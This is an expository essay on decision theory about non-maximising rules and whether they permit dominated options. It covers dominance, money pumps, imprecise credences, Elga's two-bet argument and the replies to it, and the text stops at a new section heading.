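# Non-maximising decision rules and the acceptance of dominated options

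## What maximising requires and what it means for an option to be dominated

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should follow from its beliefs and values. The orthodox answer, expected utility theory, is that an agent should maximise, which means choosing the option whose possible results are best on average, weighted by their likelihood. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have also proposed rules that do not maximise in this sense. Some are for agents whose evidence is too limited to support exact probabilities, or who cannot rank two very different goods. Others give one value absolute priority over the rest, let the agent stop at an option that is good enough, or deliberately keep it from choosing the best option. Critics usually object that such rules sometimes allow an agent to choose a dominated option, roughly one that is sure to do worse than another available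 option. How far this objection holds depends on the rule and on which of several definitions of "dominated" is used.

### Options, states and utilities

Options are the things an agent can do. States are the ways the world might be that affect the result and are, in the philosopher Johanna Thoma's words, "out of my control". An option and a state together determine an outcome. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and a probability is a number for how likely the agent thinks a state is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a stroll, taken with or without an umbrella. The table below adds invented figures and a leaky umbrella to that example.

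| Option | No rain (probability 0.7) | Rain (probability 0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroll without an umbrella | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Stroll with a sound umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stroll with a leaky umbrella | 6 | 3 | 5.1 |

An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the possible states, weighted by each state's probability: EU(A) = Σ p(s) × u(A, s), summing over the states s. The stroll without an umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, the highest of the three options, so a maximiser chooses it.

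The utilities measure how much risk the agent would take to get one outcome rather than another. For example, an agent might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. The zero and the unit are conventions, but her preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

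### Kinds of dominance

A sound umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, while a leaky one is worth 6 in dry weather and 3 in rain. The sound umbrella statewise dominates the leaky one, meaning that it does at least as well in every state and better in some. If it did better in every state, the dominance would be strict. The comparison needs no probabilities, so no weather forecast could favour the leaky umbrella.

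The sound umbrella falls a point short of the maximum, but nothing in the table dominates it, since in the rain it is worth 6 and the bare head is worth 0. Maximisers and their critics disagree about whether choosing it is a mistake, and an argument against dominated options does not settle that disagreement.

One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Russell gives an example with a pack of cards in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. Gamble A wins a scooter on any red card, a chance of 1/2. Gamble B wins it only on a club, a chance of 1/4. A stochastically dominates B, but does not statewise dominate it, because B does better if a club comes up. The conclusion that A is better than B relies on the further assumption that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter. On that assumption,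 B is exactly as good as a bet on diamonds, which A statewise dominates.

This definition works well when the agent can rank all the outcomes, but Russell shows that it can fail otherwise. Inga wants good coffee and a quiet room, and she regards them as neither equally good nor one better than the other. The first café offers both with probability 2/3 and is closed with probability 1/3, leaving her with neither. The second offers both, only the coffee, or only the quiet, with probability 1/3 each. For any outcome, the first café gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good. Its chance of something at least as good as both is 2/3, against 1/3 at the second. The cafés have equal chances of something at least as good as coffee alone (2/3), quiet alone (2/3), or neither (1). By the usual definition, the first café therefore dominates. Yet only the first carries a risk of getting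 neither, and if that outcome is bad enough, Inga should plainly choose the second. Russell instead compares the chances of reaching whole sets of outcomes, where a set that contains an outcome also contains everything at least as good. The chance of getting at least one of the two goods is 2/3 at the first café and 1 at the second, so the first no longer dominates.

A sure loss can also result from more than one choice. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet that wins 9 if it rains and loses 10 if it does not, and then a bet that wins 9 if it does not rain and loses 10 if it does. Refusing dominates neither bet, since each wins in one of the two states. But taking both loses 1 whatever the weather, while refusing both loses nothing. Taking both is therefore a dominated plan, meaning a series of choices that leaves the agent worse off, whatever happens, than another series that was open to it.

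### What a maximiser avoids

A short calculation shows why a maximiser never takes a dominated option in a single choice. The difference between two expected utilities is

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ p(s) × [u(A, s) − u(B, s)].

If A statewise dominates B, none of the brackets is negative and at least one is positive. If a state with a positive bracket has positive probability, the whole sum is positive and B cannot have the highest expected utility. If A does better only in states with probability zero, the two options tie and a maximiser may take B. Such a tie cannot occur under strict dominance, because A then does better in every state, and at least one state must have positive probability for the probabilities to add up to 1.

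The bookmaker also fails against a maximiser whose beliefs do not change. With stakes measured in utility, the bet on rain is worth taking only if the probability of rain is at least 10/19, and the bet against rain only if the probability of no rain is at least 10/19. The two probabilities cannot both be that high, so the maximiser takes at most one of the bets. The economist Peter Hammond generalised the point in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that only an agent who maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs in the standard way can always carry out the plan that looks best at the start of a series of choices. His proof assumes that the agent chooses by predicting its own later choices, and critics have attacked both that assumption and his idea of consistency.

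An agent can avoid dominated options without being a maximiser. Someone who always carries the sound umbrella, even when the chance of rain is one in a hundred, gives up an expected utility of 9.9 for 6 but never picks a dominated option. His choice could be explained as maximising with an exaggerated estimate of the chance of rain, but some undominated choices cannot be explained this way. Suppose one bet pays 10 if it rains, another pays 10 if it does not, and a third option pays 4 either way. Neither bet dominates the third option. But whatever the probability of rain, one of the bets has an expected utility of at least 5, so the third option does not maximise expected utility under any beliefs.

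Some writers would keep only the weaker of the two standards. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision theory. As Sempere (2022) describes the proposal in *Infinite Ethics 101*, one option is rationally better than another only if it stochastically dominates it, and where neither dominates, there is no fact about which is more choiceworthy. Sempere calls this absurd as a total replacement for expected value and prefers to use stochastic dominance only where expected values fail. His objection has some force in everyday cases. On the figures in the table, neither the bare-headed stroll nor the sound umbrella dominates the other, and this would still be true if the chance of rain fell to one in a million.

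### When the choice changes the odds

Statewise dominance is a sound guide only if the choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Suppose the states are a long life and a short one, which she values at 100 and 50 if she quits and at 105 and 55 if she smokes. Smoking seems to dominate because it is better by 5 in both states, but it also makes a long life less likely. If her chance of a long life is 0.8 when she quits and 0.5 when she smokes, quitting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90, and smoking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × 55 = 80.

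In the last section's calculation, each state's probability was the same whichever option the agent took. Here it varies with the option, so the terms can no longer be compared state by state.

There are two well-known ways around this. Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, would have the smoker describe the states differently, for instance by how her body is disposed to react to tobacco. Quitting cannot change that disposition, and smoking is no longer better in every state. But she must know which facts are independent of her choice before she can apply the theory, whereas Savage had hoped to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences. Richard Jeffrey's later theory weights each result by its probability given the act, as in the sum above, and does not require independent states. Stochastic dominance can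 avoid the problem in the same way, provided each option's chances are calculated given that option.

### The four conditions behind expected utility

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from an agent's preferences among lotteries. They proved that an agent's preferences meet four conditions if and only if the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A rule that departs from maximising must therefore drop at least one of these conditions or allow choices that don't follow the agent's preferences.

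Completeness requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. It rules out a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better. Many philosophers doubt that rationality demands this much. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill its gaps without breaking the other conditions. There is also evidence that people's preferences are less settled than completeness implies. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, report an experiment on two plans for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of the people who chose directly between the plans, 48% took the full clean-up. Others instead named the figure that would make the plans equally good, and only 12% of them gave answers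 that implied a preference for the full clean-up. The two methods should agree if people already had a ranking of the plans. The discrepancy is evidence against completeness as a description of people, but it does not show that a gap would be reasonable.

Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from worst to best, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. This implies that however terrible an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking for a modest gain. For example, people who say they would never risk death for ten dollars will still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

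Independence requires that an agent who prefers one option to another still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. The economist Maurice Allais found that many people's preferences violate this requirement. In one version of his example, which uses a hundred tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Yet they also prefer a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34. The second pair is the first pair with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so switching preferences violates independence.

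Different families of non-maximising rules give up different axioms. Rules for incomplete preferences give up completeness, as do the more permissive rules for imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The worst-case rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility across such a set, keeps completeness but gives up independence. If the chance of rain might be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet that pays 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise has a lowest expected utility of 3, and so does the opposite bet. If a fair coin decides which of the two to hold, the lowest expected utility rises to 5, although independence implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. Lexical rules, under which no gain in a lower-ranked value can make up for any loss in a higher-ranked one, give up continuity.

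Satisficing and deliberately limited optimisation need not drop any of the four, because an agent can have an orderly ranking and still not choose the top-ranked option.

### The money pump

The main argument for keeping the four conditions is that an agent who violates them can end up with a dominated plan. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in 1955. A newly hired academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige costs her only a little pay. But she prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging her $20 each time. She ends up with contract A again and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

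A money pump is a series of choices of this kind in which an agent, acting on her preferences, pays for something she could have kept for free. The money-pump argument assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a small fee to have the thing she prefers. It also assumes that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. Gustafsson does not accept the rarity of such deans as a defence, because he thinks a person's rationality should not depend on the situations she happens to meet.

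Her loss still depends on how she handles a sequence of swaps. Suppose the dean charges a fee only for the last swap, and let A− be contract A minus that fee.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap A for C | She holds C and hears offer 2 | She keeps A |
| 2. Swap C for B | She holds B and hears offer 3 | She keeps C |
| 3. Swap B for A, with a fee | She ends with A− | She keeps B |

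A short-sighted agent treats each offer as if it were the only one. She prefers C to A, B to C and, because the fee is small, A− to B, so she accepts all three offers and pays the fee.

Someone who uses backward induction predicts what she will choose at each later point and uses those predictions to choose now. At offer 3 she would take A−. Accepting offer 2 therefore leads to A−, while refusing it leaves her with C, which she presumably prefers, so she would refuse offer 2. Accepting offer 1 then leads to C and refusing it leaves her with A, so she accepts offer 1, stops there and pays nothing. Ulysses reasoned like this when he had himself tied to the mast. He would have liked best to sail past the sirens unbound, but he foresaw that he would not keep sailing if he were free to stop.

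Foresight defeats this pump, but not Gustafsson's version, which reverses the order of the offers. The dean first offers to go away for the fee, which would leave her with A−. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that, he offers C for A. She would accept C at the last offer, so she would accept B at the one before to avoid ending with C. Her first choice is therefore, in effect, between A− and B, and she pays the fee because she prefers A−. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept A without paying.

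Resolute choice is the policy of adopting a plan and keeping to it, even where a later choice taken alone would permit something else. In the first series, the resolute academic might plan to swap twice and stop at B. In the reversed series, she can plan to refuse every offer and keep A, but she must then refuse the last offer even though she would prefer C. Gustafsson objects that she would be acting against her own preference at the moment of choice. If she cares about keeping to plans, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and she is following her preferences after all. But he finds it irrational to value an old plan for its own sake once the reasons for it have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tends to agree, but allows that defenders of resolute choice may not regard the later points as free choices.

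The objection is strong against an agent who has to override a preference to keep to her plan, but much weaker against one who keeps to it only when she has no preference for departing from it. Gustafsson also discusses this milder policy and objects only that it is not rationally required. An agent with preferential gaps could still follow it.

### Permission and picking

Most of the rules at issue sort the available options into those the agent may take and those it may not. The agent may take any permitted option, and the rules do not always narrow the choice to one. Maximality, for instance, permits every option to which the agent prefers no other available option. It permits none of the three contracts in the academic's cycle, because she prefers another contract to each. If an agent has preferential gaps, maximality may permit many options. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post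 on the LessWrong forum, describes these as options the agent "doesn't mind picking between".

Expected utility theory also permits either choice when two options tie, but adding a penny to one of them breaks the tie. A preferential gap can remain after the penny is added, so agents with such gaps may often face choices where either option is permitted.

This affects how much a money pump proves. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and non-forcing if rationality permits her to go along at every step but also permits her to refuse at one or more. The academic with cyclic preferences faces a forcing pump in the reversed series, provided she reasons backwards. A dean can't rely on a non-forcing pump to make money, since the agent may stop while holding something he would rather have kept. Gustafsson nevertheless holds that an agent who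 completes such a series, knowing what lay ahead, has been irrational. A defender of the rule can answer that permitting a bad series of choices is different from requiring it.

How often an agent ends up with the dominated combination depends on how it picks when the rule permits either answer. An agent that tosses a coin for each of two such yes-or-no choices reaches any given combination a quarter of the time. An agent that always declines an offer it does not positively prefer may never reach the dominated one. Both agents obey the same rule, and someone who knew only the rule and the agents' beliefs and preferences could not tell them apart.

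## Two bets on the same event: imprecise credences

A rule can permit several options because the agent cannot rank two outcomes, or because her evidence does not tell her how likely the outcomes are. Expected utility theory requires a single probability for each state, which the evidence sometimes provides. If 83% of several thousand tosses of a biased coin landed heads, a person should be very close to 83% confident of heads on the next toss. Someone who knows almost nothing about births in 1984 should still be about 50% confident that the number of them was even. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, contrasts these examples with one that has no obvious probability. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The next object might be toothpaste again, but nobody has statistics on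 such bags, and 18%, 54% and 91% seem equally hard to defend.

Many philosophers think the right response to such evidence is an imprecise credence. The probability functions in the agent's set might together give the claim about toothpaste every value from 0.1 to 0.8. Isaac Levi, James Joyce and other defenders of this view hold that even an agent with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on 0.54 given the same evidence.

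Elga holds that a perfectly rational agent always has exact credences, though he leaves open whether two such agents could have different credences on the same evidence. He argues that anyone who allows imprecise credences must say which options those credences permit an agent to choose, and he finds no acceptable answer.

### Two bets that cannot both lose

Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Elga offers an agent bet A and, as soon as she answers, bet B.

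| Plan | If H | If not-H |
|---|---|---|
| Take only A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Take only B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Take both | +$5 | +$5 |
| Take neither | $0 | $0 |

The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming. Nothing will change her opinion about H between them, she cares only about money, and each extra dollar is worth the same to her. If p is her probability for H, the expected payoffs are

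A: −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p

B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10.

Bet A is worth taking when p is below 0.6, and bet B when p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so an agent with an exact credence always takes at least one bet. At 0.5 she takes both. At 0.7 she takes only B, because on average she would gain 7.5 from B and lose 2.5 on A.

If her credences instead range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A ranges from $12.50 down to −$5, and that of bet B from −$7.50 up to $10. It seems natural that she may take or leave each of them. But if she refuses both she gets nothing, when taking both would have earned her $5 whatever the weather. Refusing both is therefore a dominated plan, whereas with the bookmaker's two bets the mistake was to take both.

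### Maximality and E-admissibility

Two well-known rules leave each bet optional when it is offered alone. Maximality permits an option unless some other available option has a higher expected utility on every probability function in the set. E-admissibility permits an option only if, on at least one function in the set, it has the highest expected utility of all the options. The rules agree whenever there are two options but can disagree when there are three.

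The difference shows when a sure payment of 4 is added as a third option to the previous section's two opposite bets. Let f be the bet that pays 10 if H, g the opposite bet, and h the sure 4, and let the agent's credence in H range from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Option | Expected payoff | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10p | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| g | 10 − 10p | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| h | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

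Maximality permits h because neither f nor g beats it on every credence function in the set. Option f is worth only 2 at a credence of 0.2, and g is worth only 2 at 0.8. E-admissibility forbids h because it is not the best option at any credence. An agent who takes h can defend it against f by citing a low credence and against g by citing a high one, but no single credence in her set supports both defences.

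A coin toss between f and g has a higher expected payoff than h whether or not H is true. In either case she has a half chance of getting the winning bet, so the toss has an expected payoff of 5, while h pays 4. This is weaker than ordinary statewise dominance, since the coin may pick the losing bet and leave her with nothing. If the toss is one of the options, maximality forbids h too, because 5 exceeds 4 on every credence function. She must then keep whichever bet the coin picks. If it picks f and she can still swap f for h, both rules allow the swap.

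Neither rule would permit refusing both of Elga's bets if the agent had to choose among all four plans at once, because taking both is worth 5 on every function and taking neither is worth 0. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves more generally that in a single choice, neither rule ever permits an option that does worse than another in every state. A looser rule, interval dominance, can permit such an option. It permits an option if its highest expected utility is no lower than the lowest expected utility of every rival. Suppose one option pays 2 in one state and 4 in the other, a second pays 1 and 3, and the agent's credence in the first state runs from 0 to 1. The second option pays 1 less in both states, but its highest expected payoff is 3 and the first option's lowest is 2, so interval dominance permits it.

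Maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to refuse both bets only because Elga splits the choice in two. Chandler points out that an agent who thinks ahead would not value bet A in isolation, as Elga's calculation does, because her total winnings also depend on B. But even with this correction, the rules can permit her to refuse both. Suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of taking B later, whether or not she takes A. On the function that gives H a probability of 0.8, refusing A has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and accepting it has an expected value of −5 + 5 = 0, so both rules permit her to refuse A. When she is later offered B, its expected value is −7.5 on the function that gives H a probability of 0.1, so both rules permit her to refuse B as well.

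An agent who declines whatever she does not positively prefer can avoid other dominated plans, but here she would refuse both bets every time.

### Elga's search for a rule

Elga rejects every rule that permits refusing both bets. He admits that he has no further argument for this, and asks the reader to imagine vividly an agent who knows what is coming and cares only about money. Levi had considered similar cases and accepted the result. In Levi's view, a rational agent need not use the same probability function in two different decisions.

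A rule can also be too strict. The midpoint rule tells an agent whose credences run from 0.1 to 0.8 to bet as if her credence were 0.45. She then takes both bets, since A is worth $3.75 to her and B $1.25. But she must also value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if the stranger's next object is toothpaste. Elga argues that evidence too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.45 is also too thin to support that price. Under this rule, only the midpoint of her range affects her choices.

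Elga later found the midpoint rule to be worse than he had thought. His *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) credits Sarah Moss with an example in which an agent who follows the rule bets as no agent with exact credences would. To illustrate, suppose three horses are racing and someone's credence that each will win runs from 0 to 1. The midpoint for each horse is 1/2, so she values a ticket that pays $100 if that horse wins at $50. She could end up paying $150 for the three tickets by buying them one at a time, though together they pay exactly $100.

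Other rules are meant to leave a bet like B optional when it is offered alone, but to prevent the agent from refusing it after she has refused A. Under one such rule, she narrows her credences whenever she acts. Refusing A makes sense only if H is at least 0.6 likely, so refusing it would narrow her range from 0.1–0.8 to 0.6–0.8, and she would then want B. Elga objects that she would be changing her mind without learning anything new. For example, if her credence in rain leaves her free to wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would make her more confident of rain.

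She might instead keep her beliefs and, when she refuses A, plan to accept B. She then carries out the plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of credences about rain. In one situation, Sally has refused A and is then offered B. In another, B is the only bet she is offered. In both, accepting B would win her $15 or lose her $10, refusing it would bring her nothing, and her opinion about rain is the same. Elga concludes that rationality must permit the same choices in both. Sally would have a reason to keep to her plan if breaking it upset her, but by assumption it does not. Without such a reason, a ban on breaking plans seems to him no better justified than a ban on breaking mirrors.

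The last rule Elga considers applies to whole sequences of choices. It permits refusing either A or B, but not one after the other. He replies with Sally's case again. Under this rule too, she would be wrong to refuse B in the first situation but not in the second.

### Whether refusing both is irrational

The case against imprecise credences thus rests on two claims: that an agent must not refuse both bets, and that what she may do about B cannot depend on what she did about A. Critics have attacked both claims.

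Chandler questions whether Elga's first premise follows from any principle that people already accept. It does not follow from a ban on dominated options, because the agent never gets to choose directly between taking both bets and taking neither. The premise also assumes little about the agent's self-knowledge. Chandler adds the assumptions that she knows her own credences, remembers her first answer, and is certain at the outset that she will remember it, that her opinion about H will not change, and that her second choice will be rational. He proves that, under these assumptions, the worst-case rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected utility, never leads her to refuse both bets. Elga had already conceded in his errata that his argument fails against this rule. But Chandler also proves that maximality and E-admissibility still permit her to refuse both, so his reply defends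 imprecise credences but not the permissive rules that seem to suit them best.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga relies on implicit principles of rationality that are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of decisions without them. Elga's argument about Sally, for example, assumes that an agent's past choices can't affect what she may do now unless they change the consequences or her beliefs. That seems right when a plan would require her to act against her present preference. But Sally has no preference between accepting and refusing B, so she would give up nothing she wants by keeping to her plan. Elga can still reply that she has no reason to keep to it either, and that rationality can't require her to do so without one.

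In *Credal Dilemmas* (2015), Moss defends a different view, modelled on moral dilemmas. When an agent with imprecise credences acts, she identifies with one of the precise opinions in her set, and she may later identify with another. If she refuses A in one frame of mind and B in another, she may simply have changed her mind. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, accepts that some double refusals look reasonable for this reason. She says the persuasive cases are those in which a lot of time passes between the bets or the agent shows signs of real mental effort. But Elga offers his bets in quick succession, and he can choose a claim that nobody would agonise over. Someone who immediately refuses both bets has hardly worked her way to a new opinion, so Moss's defence does not apply to her.

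### Taking the first bet as a precaution

Most of these replies reject one of Elga's demands. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, grants them all for the sake of argument and finds a rule that meets them. He starts from the idea that the argument about Sally only rules out letting her past choices affect her present ones, so when she hears about A, she can still consider what she might later do about B.

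Under Sud's rule, Forward Looking, the agent compares plans that begin with her present choice. A plan is admissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one credence function in her set. She may take a step only if it belongs to an admissible plan. Some steps could still lead her, through later choices the rule permits, into an inadmissible plan. She must avoid such a step if another would keep her out of inadmissible plans whatever she later picks.

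In Elga's case the admissible plans are taking both bets, taking only A and taking only B. If the agent refuses A, she knows that she may later refuse B too and end with nothing. If she accepts A, she completes an admissible plan whether or not she takes B. So she must accept A, and may then accept or refuse B. The rule permits her to refuse B when it is offered alone, and does not depend on her earlier choices.

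Sud proves that the rule works for any finite series of choices, each between two bets on the same claim, if the agent knows the series in advance and keeps the same opinion and values. The proof uses the credence at which the two options in each choice are equally good, which is 0.6 for bet A and 0.4 for bet B. If such tie points fall within the agent's range, whatever the rule permits her to do is also best for someone whose exact credence is the last of them in the series. Elga's agent therefore acts as if her credence in H were 0.4, at which A is worth 5. If Elga had offered B first, the agent would have had to act as if her credence were 0.6 and accept B. Sud notes that some people object to this dependence on the order of the bets, though he does not. The dependence brings back a little of what was wrong with the midpoint rule, since the order of the offers, not the evidence about H,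 determines the credence she must act on.

Oddly, what Forward Looking permits also depends on who makes the second choice. Suppose Annie decides about A, and her twin Anjali, who has the same credences and cares only about Annie's money, decides about B. The sums at stake are the same as before, but Forward Looking now permits Annie to refuse A because B is no longer hers to decide. Sud replies that refusing both bets does not seem irrational when two people share the decisions, so the identity of the chooser may matter.

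The rule fails when the choices are slightly more complex. In a game show, Michael picks one of doors 1 to 3 and then one of doors 4 to 6. The prizes depend on a claim q about which he has no settled opinion, so his credences in q range from 0 to 1. Door 1 pays $9 if q is true and $5 if it is false, door 2 pays $5 and $10, and door 3 pays $8 and $7. Door 4 adds $4 if q is true and subtracts $4 if it is false, door 5 does the reverse, and door 6 adds $2 either way. The table gives his total winnings, first if q is true and then if it is false.

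| First choice | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 / 1 | 5 / 9 (dominated) | 11 / 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 / 6 (dominated) | 1 / 14 | 7 / 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 11 (dominated) | 10 / 9 |

Opening door 1 and then door 5 pays less than opening door 2 and then door 6, whether q is true or false. Every row contains a plan that another plan beats in this way. When Michael reaches the second choice, each of doors 4 to 6 is best according to some credence function in his set, so a permissive rule lets him open any of them. He can therefore end up with a beaten plan whichever door he opens first.

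An agent with an exact credence would never complete a dominated plan here. He would also never open door 3 and then door 4, because at every credence some other plan has a higher expected payoff, although no other plan beats it in both states. Maximality permits this plan and E-admissibility forbids it, as with option h.

Sud presents his game as a repair to Elga's argument, and it shows that foresight cannot protect a permissive agent in general. He leaves open whether avoiding risky first steps could be one requirement among others. Avoiding them protects the agent less than keeping to a plan does. Michael would be safe if he could settle on door 2 followed by door 6 and then carry out that plan, but Elga's argument about Sally rules out any requirement that he do so.

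### Whether backward induction already solves the case

The worst-case rule escapes Elga's argument because an agent who follows it can predict her own choices. She knows that she would accept B after accepting A and refuse B after refusing A, so her first choice is in effect between $5 for certain and nothing. Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences typically cannot predict their own choices in this way.

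Her example, from 2016, is a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on New Year's Day 2025. Someone might gladly buy it for one cent and refuse it at 99 cents, but waver at 45 cents and decide on a whim. With the same evidence and preferences, they could easily have decided the other way, as they could if asked whether a jar they had only glimpsed held at least 150 sweets. With a $1 ticket on a fair coin toss, they would waver only at exactly 50 cents, whereas an imprecise credence spanning 0.1 to 0.8 would make them waver at any price from 10 to 80 cents.

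If this instability is a mark of imprecise credences, a rule that settles her answer to B in advance does not accurately describe the people it was meant for. Mahtani claims only that instability is typical, because someone could regulate her whims, for instance by accepting every bet about which she is undecided. A defender of the worst-case rule could also treat the rule as an idealised model. But the reply to Elga requires that the agent follow the rule exactly and know that she will, and treating the rule as an idealised model does not establish that she meets these conditions.

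The objection is strong against rules that leave nothing open, but weaker against Forward Looking, which only requires the agent to know that she might refuse B, not to predict whether she will. Mahtani herself thinks that rules about plans or sequences are the serious contenders, because they can allow wavering over isolated bets and still explain why no sensible person turns down both of Elga's. Elga's own view fares badly by the same standard. If exact credences imply stable betting, everyone who wavers at 45 cents is irrational. If they don't, exact credences no longer explain why people take at least one of the two bets.

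A dispute about foresight resumed on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026. Grilo's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026) summarised Elga's paper and endorsed its conclusion. Michael St Jules replied that backward induction solves the case without requiring the agent to commit herself. If she accepts A, she has no chance of refusing both bets. If she refuses A and cannot guarantee that she will accept B, she has some chance of refusing both. Comparing the two first moves state by state, he argued that accepting A is better in some states and that neither move is better in the rest, so the agent can ignore the rest and accept A.

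This is close to Sud's reasoning, but comparing states requires an assumption that Sud's version does not. Accepting A looks clearly better than refusing it only where the agent would accept B after accepting A but refuse B after refusing A. Suppose she will decide about B by tossing a coin that would land the same way whatever she did about A. Then accepting A only adds A's own payoff, a loss of $10 or a gain of $15, so however the coin lands, accepting A is not certain to beat refusing it. If she would instead toss one coin after accepting A and a separate coin after refusing it, there is a one in four chance that accepting A leads to a certain $5 where refusing it would have led to nothing. Sud avoids this complication by asking only whether the resulting plan would be admissible.

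Grilo objected that imprecise credences are supposed to leave bet A optional. St Jules answered that they need do so only when A is offered alone. This seems right, since defenders of imprecision don't have to hold that the other bets on offer make no difference. In the comments on Grilo's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, another reader, Evan, proposed treating the case as one choice among four plans and ruling out the plan of taking neither bet. Grilo responded with objections, drafted by the AI model Claude on Elga's behalf, that ruling out this plan in advance does not explain what stops the agent from refusing B once she has refused A. Evan had said that a rational agent would take B at that point because she had already judged it better than nothing, but an agent with credences on both sides of 0.4 has made no such judgment.

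From backward induction alone, the agent can therefore conclude only that her later choice might go either way. Backward induction solves Elga's case if she also has a rule for guarding against that later freedom, but Sud's game-show example illustrates the limit of this solution.

### Thin evidence and lost guidance

In return, imprecise credences can represent having no opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* motivates the theory by noting that precise probabilities seem to ascribe more determinate attitudes than the evidence warrants. Chandler gives a more exact version of this complaint, which can be illustrated with an invented example. A train will cover 60 kilometres in between one and two hours, and a passenger knows nothing more. If she spreads her confidence evenly over the possible times, the chance of arriving within 90 minutes is 1/2. Arriving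 within 90 minutes means averaging at least 40 kilometres an hour. The possible speeds run from 30 to 60, and if she spreads her confidence evenly over those instead, the chance is 2/3. No single probability function spreads confidence evenly over both times and speeds. A set containing every distribution over the possible times avoids the problem, since the chance then ranges from 0 to 1 however she describes the journey.

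The same width leaves her with little guidance when she has to act, and this matters most for decisions whose effects reach far into the future. John Maynard Keynes, whom Elga cites, thought there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability about the price of copper twenty years ahead. Suppose a donation would do 100 units of good within a few years, and the expected value of its later effects could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Compared with not giving, the donation is worth between −900 and 1,100, so maximality permits either giving or keeping the money. Doubling the near-term good to 200 changes the range to −800 to 1,200, and maximality still permits either.

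Grilo mentions a recent argument of this kind, which concludes that impartial altruism gives no justification for preferring any action to another, because people are unaware of much that their actions might bring about. The argument does not worry him because it relies on imprecise probabilities, which he thinks Elga has refuted. But Elga's bets do not determine which exact figure the donor should adopt. On Elga's view, one rational donor could put the later effects at −300 and refuse, while another with the same evidence could put them at 300 and give. St Jules asks whether relying on a number because it happened to come to mind is any better than the supposed fault in the imprecise agent. Each donor can use a precise credence to decide what to do, but where the evidence supports no figure, the decision is no better than a guess.

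Considering options together may restore some guidance. Bets A and B are each optional alone, but accepting both is better than accepting neither on every credence function in the set. Evan suggested that charitable causes could work the same way. Someone might worry that climate policy slows economic growth and that growth harms the climate, yet find that supporting both does good on every view she takes seriously. To find this out, she must know how the uncertain effects of one cause offset those of the other. Elga's bettor can work this out from the terms of the bets, but a donor cannot do the same for effects that nobody has thought of.

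## Paying to avoid free information: worst-case rules

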